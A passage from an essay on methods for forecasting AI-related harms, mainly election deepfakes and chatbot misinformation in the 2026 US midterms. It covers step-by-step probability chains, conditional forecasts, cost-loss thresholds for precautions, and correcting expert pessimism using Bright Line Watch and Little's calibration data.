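Forecasters can misuse this adjustment by announcing a jump in capability after every new model, so that they never learn anything from a year with little harm, or by never accepting that a jump has happened, so that they rely on an outdated record. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which observable events will trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own. For election fakes, a forecaster could plan to discount the old record if a cloned voice fools most listeners in a controlled test, or if campaigns begin sending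 chatbots to argue with voters.

### Breaking a harm into steps

A deepfake can decide an election only if several things happen in turn. People must be able to make a convincing one (capability), somebody must make one to mislead voters (use), it must get to enough of them (reach), and it must change enough votes (effect). An illustrative forecast for one election might be:

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.019

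The result is about 2 percent. Each number after the first is the chance of that step if the earlier ones have happened, so 0.05 is the chance that a deepfake changes the outcome of the vote once it has reached enough voters.

Writing the steps down helps keep the forecaster from overreacting to a demonstration. If she sees a flawless fake and raises her probability for the capability step from 95 to 100 percent, her forecast goes from 1.9 to 2.0 percent. Even after the first three steps have happened, it should be only 5 percent, though someone with only a general sense of alarm might feel that the prediction was coming true.

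The early steps did happen in the 2026 midterms. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that Abdiaziz Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, ran on popular chatbots between February and August, with more in October. Most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. These tests are evidence about capability and about how little help voters would get from chatbots in spotting a fake.

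The evidence of use is just as clear. Campaigns ran AI ads on a large scale, and Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping in October. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world, some of which published them. The campaign ads also reached people, because campaigns paid to show them.

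Evidence that AI content exists can easily be mistaken for evidence of how much disinformation people see. On the day before the vote, Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that AI-driven disinformation was "flooding voters' feeds" and cited the 220 AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found. But that count includes obvious cartoons, so it does not measure how much disinformation voters saw.

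Evidence is missing for the last step, the effect of deepfakes on votes. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Texas Senate race. Javaid reported that Republicans, whose side ran most of the AI ads, had suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot. The fakes did not defeat Talarico, but they could have reduced his vote share by a point or two without anyone being able to tell. A forecaster who had given the fakes a 5 percent chance of changing the result has little reason to revise her estimate, because she already thought this outcome was 95 percent likely.

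A forecaster can use the same method on harms that don't involve deepfakes. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. It also reports an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. If each of those adults asked one such question, between 0.4 and 0.6 percent of all adults got a wrong answer, which is more than a million people. Nobody has measured how many of them then missed their chance to vote. Greene's questions may also have been harder than the ones voters ask, and accuracy was lower in Spanish.

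The 8 percent also limits how far chatbots could have persuaded voters in 2026. Even if every one of those users had argued with a chatbot built to persuade them, the margin in the earlier example of a state with a million voters would have changed by only about 0.3 points after a month. The actual change was probably far smaller, because Bode and Groome report that most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the election date.

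### Mistakes in multiplying

A long chain of steps can make almost anything look impossible. Suppose the forecaster adds three more steps at 80 percent each: the platform leaves the video up, journalists fail to expose it, and voters remember it. Her estimate falls from 1.9 percent to 1.0 percent. But if she had already allowed for removal, exposure and forgetting when she gave the effect step only a 5 percent chance, she has counted them twice.

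A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and imagine so many separate routes to a harm that their probabilities add up to too much, as Tetlock's experts did with the break-up of Canada. A simple check is to also estimate the probability of the harm directly. If the direct estimate is 10 percent and the chain gives 2 percent, at least one is wrong, and she should find out which before publishing either.

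People also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the chance of a later one. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked experts and AI forecasting systems how likely various attacks on democracy were, and then how likely each was to succeed if someone attempted it. The written explanation from one AI system, FutureSearch, showed that it had failed to assume the attempt, and Bright Line Watch suspects that some of the human experts made the same mistake.

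The answers still show why the steps are worth separating. Experts gave a 39 percent chance that the Justice Department would announce a case against a leading opposition politician in 2027 or 2028 and that charges would follow in the first such case. But if the department did announce one, they put the chance of a conviction by the end of 2030 at 7 percent, which implies an overall chance of conviction of about 3 percent. Either number could fairly appear in a headline about "the prosecution of opponents".

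### Forecasting with and without countermeasures

A forecaster whose warning might prompt a precaution should give two probabilities, one if the precaution is taken and one if it isn't. Suppose she says that a robocall with a cloned voice has a 60 percent chance of reaching a million voters if regulators do nothing, and a 10 percent chance if they ban such calls and fine the callers. She also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they act. Her overall forecast is then 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10, or 20 percent.

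The regulators act, and no such call goes out. Only the 10 percent forecast's condition was met, so her Brier score is 0.01. A critic who scored her on the 60 percent forecast instead would give her 0.36, counting the ban's success as her mistake. If she had published only the 60 percent forecast, she could have objected, but she would have had no evidence that she expected the ban to work.

Nobody will ever score the 60 percent, so she could have said 99 percent at no risk. She can make the claim easier to test by also forecasting something that should happen even if the ban works, such as how many illegal calls regulators will trace. If they look hard and find nobody trying, either the ban deterred everyone or the danger was smaller than she thought. She can also check places that have no ban, with the same reservations that apply to Italy and Y2K. The Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped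 is similarly useful as evidence that somebody was trying, although it does not show how many readers the stories would have reached.

Conditional forecasts can mislead in a subtler way, because people tend to take precautions when they are in danger. In a hypothetical world, half of election years are threatening and half are calm.

| | Threatening year | Calm year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that platforms adopt safeguards | 90% | 20% |
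| Chance of harm with safeguards | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of harm without safeguards | 30% | 2% |

The safeguards cut the risk by two-thirds in threatening years and by half in calm ones. But most of the years with safeguards are threatening, and most of those without are calm. A well-informed forecaster would therefore give harm an 8 percent chance "if platforms adopt safeguards" and a 5 percent chance "if they do not". Both forecasts would be correct, but a reader would wrongly conclude that safeguards increase the risk.

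A forecaster can avoid this by holding the danger fixed in the question. The biosecurity forecasters did so by assuming the same advance in AI in their estimates with and without safeguards. For elections, the condition could specify how many fakes are circulating, or that a law takes effect on a given date whatever happens beforehand.

### Separating the probability from the decision

A forecaster who thinks a harm is 2 percent likely may be tempted to call it "likely" so that people guard against it. When it doesn't happen, critics who resent the burden of the precautions may be tempted to call it impossible. Both would be misstating the probability to argue about what to do.

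The standard rule keeps the two apart. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would prevent, and *p* the probability of the harm. Taking the precaution costs *C* for certain. Doing without it costs *pL* on average. Acting therefore pays when

*p* > *C* / *L*

This rule produced the 20 percent threshold in LeClerc's road-salting experiment. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1 percent. At that probability there are 99 false alarms for every real event, and the 100 precautions cost as much as the loss they prevent.

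Katja Grace, who led a large survey of AI researchers, points out on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that the boy who cried wolf was lying, whereas people now say "crying wolf" about anyone who was openly alarmed by something that turned out fine. Several people had asked her whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf about an early GPT model. She knew of no one who had, but she thought that rushing to deny it accepted the premise that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. People who see real risks may then keep quiet because they think they get only one chance to warn others.

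Her arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss, that a false alarm causes no loss beyond the cost of the precaution, and that the precaution does no harm of its own. Relaxing these assumptions lowers the number of false alarms worth accepting. In this illustrative table, the precaution costs 1 unit and the harm causes a loss of 100 units.

| Assumption | Act above | False alarms justified per real event |
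|---|---|---|
| Grace's case | 1% | 99 |
| The precaution prevents only half the loss | 2% | 49 |
| Each false alarm also costs 1 unit in lost trust | 2% | 49 |
| The precaution has a 0.5% chance of causing an equally large loss itself | 1.5% | 65 |
| All three together | 4.9% | 19 |

The loss of trust from a false alarm is uncertain because the tornado studies disagree about how much people discount later warnings. For AI and elections, the harm from the countermeasure could matter most. A law that lets officials remove fake videos also lets them remove genuine ones, and a government that wants to stay in power might do so. If the risk of such abuse is as high as 1 percent, the threshold doubles even if the law works perfectly.

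Even with all three, there are still 19 false alarms for each real event, so Grace's main point holds. People who mock a warning because nothing happened once are using a standard that would make almost any precaution against a rare disaster look foolish.

The repeated cost of precautions is a more serious objection. A precaution that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 breaks even on average if the true probability is 1 percent. But if the person giving the warnings says 1 percent when the truth is 0.2 percent, people will spend 500 units on precautions for each loss of 100 they prevent. With probabilities this small, it could take hundreds of cases to discover the exaggeration. One of Grace's readers suspected that people hate false alarms because alarms are going off all the time, which is a reasonable complaint from someone who hears warnings about twenty different dangers. Grace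 agrees that there must be some limit, and does not want people who give warnings to excuse any number of failures by saying that each was unlikely. Her solution is to collect and score people's predictions.

Two people can accept the same forecast and still decide differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation in different ways. If the forecaster states *p* on its own, both can use it with their own *C* and *L*. The forecaster can also say that she thinks the precaution is worth taking, as long as readers can tell which statement is the forecast.

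### Keeping score and correcting for past bias

A forecaster who has kept her old forecasts can check whether she is usually too alarmed and adjust her next one. Groups can do the same. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by the political scientist Andrew Little, compares forecasts from Bright Line Watch's expert surveys with what happened. It covers 69 events with known outcomes that Little and the group classed as clearly bad for democracy. The experts gave these events an average chance of 45 percent, but only 22 percent happened. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44 and 11 percent.

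The experts knew which events were more likely than others. Of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than a 50 percent chance, one happened. Of the 16 above 75 percent, 13 happened. Only about one of the 13 events between 50 and 75 percent can have happened. The experts were therefore wrong mainly about events they considered somewhat more likely than not, and alarmed commentary about AI also tends to be about events in that range.

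Little fitted a curve that converts the experts' median forecasts into the rates at which such events had happened. He scored the results by mean squared error, which is the average Brier score.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Saying 50 percent every time | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, adjusted for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median, adjusted for pessimism | 0.10 |

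Saying 50 percent every time is an easy standard to beat. Someone who said 22 percent every time, knowing only that 22 percent of these events happen, would have scored 0.17, the same as the 254 experts before the adjustment. The adjusted score of 0.10 is much better, but it probably overstates the method's accuracy, since Little appears to have fitted the curve to the same 69 events on which he scored it.

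Bright Line Watch now applies this correction to new forecasts. Its July 2026 report adjusts the experts' median forecasts for their record of pessimism and calls the results "calibrated." The calibrated expert forecast was a 14 percent chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive Senate and governor races would refuse to concede after the midterms. Metaculus forecasters gave 17 percent, and three AI systems gave between 26 and 42 percent. The question closes at the end of 2026, and the result will be a small test of the correction. The group could not adjust the experts' estimates of whether such attempts would succeed, because it had never collected forecasts of that kind before, but it suspects that those estimates are also too pessimistic.

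A forecaster without enough data for a curve can use a cruder correction, which is to divide every expert's odds by three. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50 percent is odds of 1. Dividing by three turns an average forecast of 45 percent into about 21 percent, close to the true rate. It turns 70 percent into 44 and 50 percent into 25, while Little's curve gives 41 and 14. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains that the people who use a forecast can make this sort of correction themselves, as an investor might if he thinks his advisers are always too optimistic.

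Forecasters should not apply this discount to every forecast about AI. In the tournament and the surveys, they usually underestimated AI's capabilities but overestimated how well novices using AI would do in a laboratory. Suppose a panel gives a capability a 30 percent chance of arriving and a harm a 10 percent chance if it does, so the chance of both is 3 percent. Now suppose that capabilities the panel called 30 percent likely have arrived 60 percent of the time, and that harms it called 10 percent likely have happened 4 percent of the time. The corrected forecast is 0.6 × 0.04, or 2.4 percent. Someone who remembers only the false alarms will correct only the harm estimate and get 1.2 percent, while someone who remembers only the misses will correct only the capability estimate and get 6 percent.

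Combining forecasts also helps, because individual errors partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For rare harms, the method of combining matters a lot. Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 20 percent. The average is 4.4 percent and the median is 0.5 percent. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* notes that averages tend to overstate the chance of unlikely events, which favours the median here. But the median would be the same if the fifth person had said 1 percent, so it doesn't reflect how high her estimate is, and she may be the only one who has seen the unreleased model. A forecaster should report both numbers and find out why the fifth person disagrees.

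### Rare events

Forecasters need outcomes to score their predictions, but the most feared harms have hardly ever occurred. If an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, those cases can rule out only rates above roughly 3/*n* at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Sixty elections without a given harm are therefore enough to reject a 5 percent chance per election. Rejecting a 1 percent chance would take 300 elections, and rejecting a 0.1 percent chance would take 3,000, by which time the technology would be very different.

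Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked experts what the field should study first, and the experts ranked how to check partly resolved forecasts among the highest priorities. Breaking a harm into steps helps a little, because a forecaster can be scored on capability and use long before she can be scored on the disaster. Good scores on those steps would show that she understands the technology, but not that her 5 percent for the last step is right.

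### Choosing the comparable cases

A base rate depends on which cases the forecaster counts as comparable, and for a new technology a single case can change it a lot. If deepfakes have decided none of 60 elections, Laplace's rule gives a 1/62 chance, or 1.6 percent, that one will decide the next. If the forecaster adds Slovakia's 2023 election, a doubtful case, and decides that the fake recording made Šimečka's party lose, the figure roughly doubles to 2/63, or 3.2 percent.

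The AI systems that Bright Line Watch consulted had the same difficulty. To estimate the chance of a new investigation or prosecution of a president's opponents, they had to choose between the rate over the half-century since Watergate and the rate in 2025 and 2026, when the government had behaved very differently. There is no formula for making this choice, but a forecaster can at least calculate the answer both ways before she sees the outcome, and publish the range if the two are far apart. Both sides of the Y2K argument chose their comparison afterwards, and so each came to think the evidence supported its view.

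### Outcomes nobody can observe

Some harms would not produce an event that a forecast can be scored against. For example, warnings and fakes together might gradually make voters doubt genuine recordings. The forecaster needs a substitute that someone measures regularly, such as the share of people who trust the vote count, but that share also changes for other reasons. Bright Line Watch found that the share of Republicans who were confident in the national count fell from 70 to 58 percent between early 2026 and July, while among Democrats it rose from 55 to 66 percent. The group suggests that one cause was the growing likelihood of a Democratic victory in Congress. A two-point drop caused by deepfakes would be hard to detect among changes of that size.

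A question can also fail to resolve because the answer is not public. Metaculus cancelled one of the group's questions, about whether regulators would approve a large merger after a payment linked to the president, partly because the answer depended on information the government does not publish. A question about AI incidents inside companies could easily fail in the same way. Before asking one, a forecaster should name the public document that would settle it. If there is none, she should treat her probability as an opinion that no one will be able to check.

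### When a simple trend does better

In the 2022 tournament, neither the individual forecasters nor their combined median clearly beat a rule that extended the current trend. Extending a trend works well for some questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that a standard AI textbook in 1995 plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997.

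A forecaster should begin with the trend wherever there is one, and write down a reason before departing from it. Capability forecasts often have a trend to start from, because researchers measure the same skill year after year. Trends in how people use AI are harder to establish. The Wesleyan researchers, for example, had only one figure for AI advertising before the 2026 campaign, which is not enough to show a trend.

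Extending the trend works worst for forecasting the harm itself. If a forecaster extends a record with no decisive deepfakes, the result is the sceptic's forecast that there will never be one. The average effect of ordinary campaign ads is a better starting point because it is small but not zero. The forecaster can raise that estimate if experiments show that a new kind of message is more persuasive.
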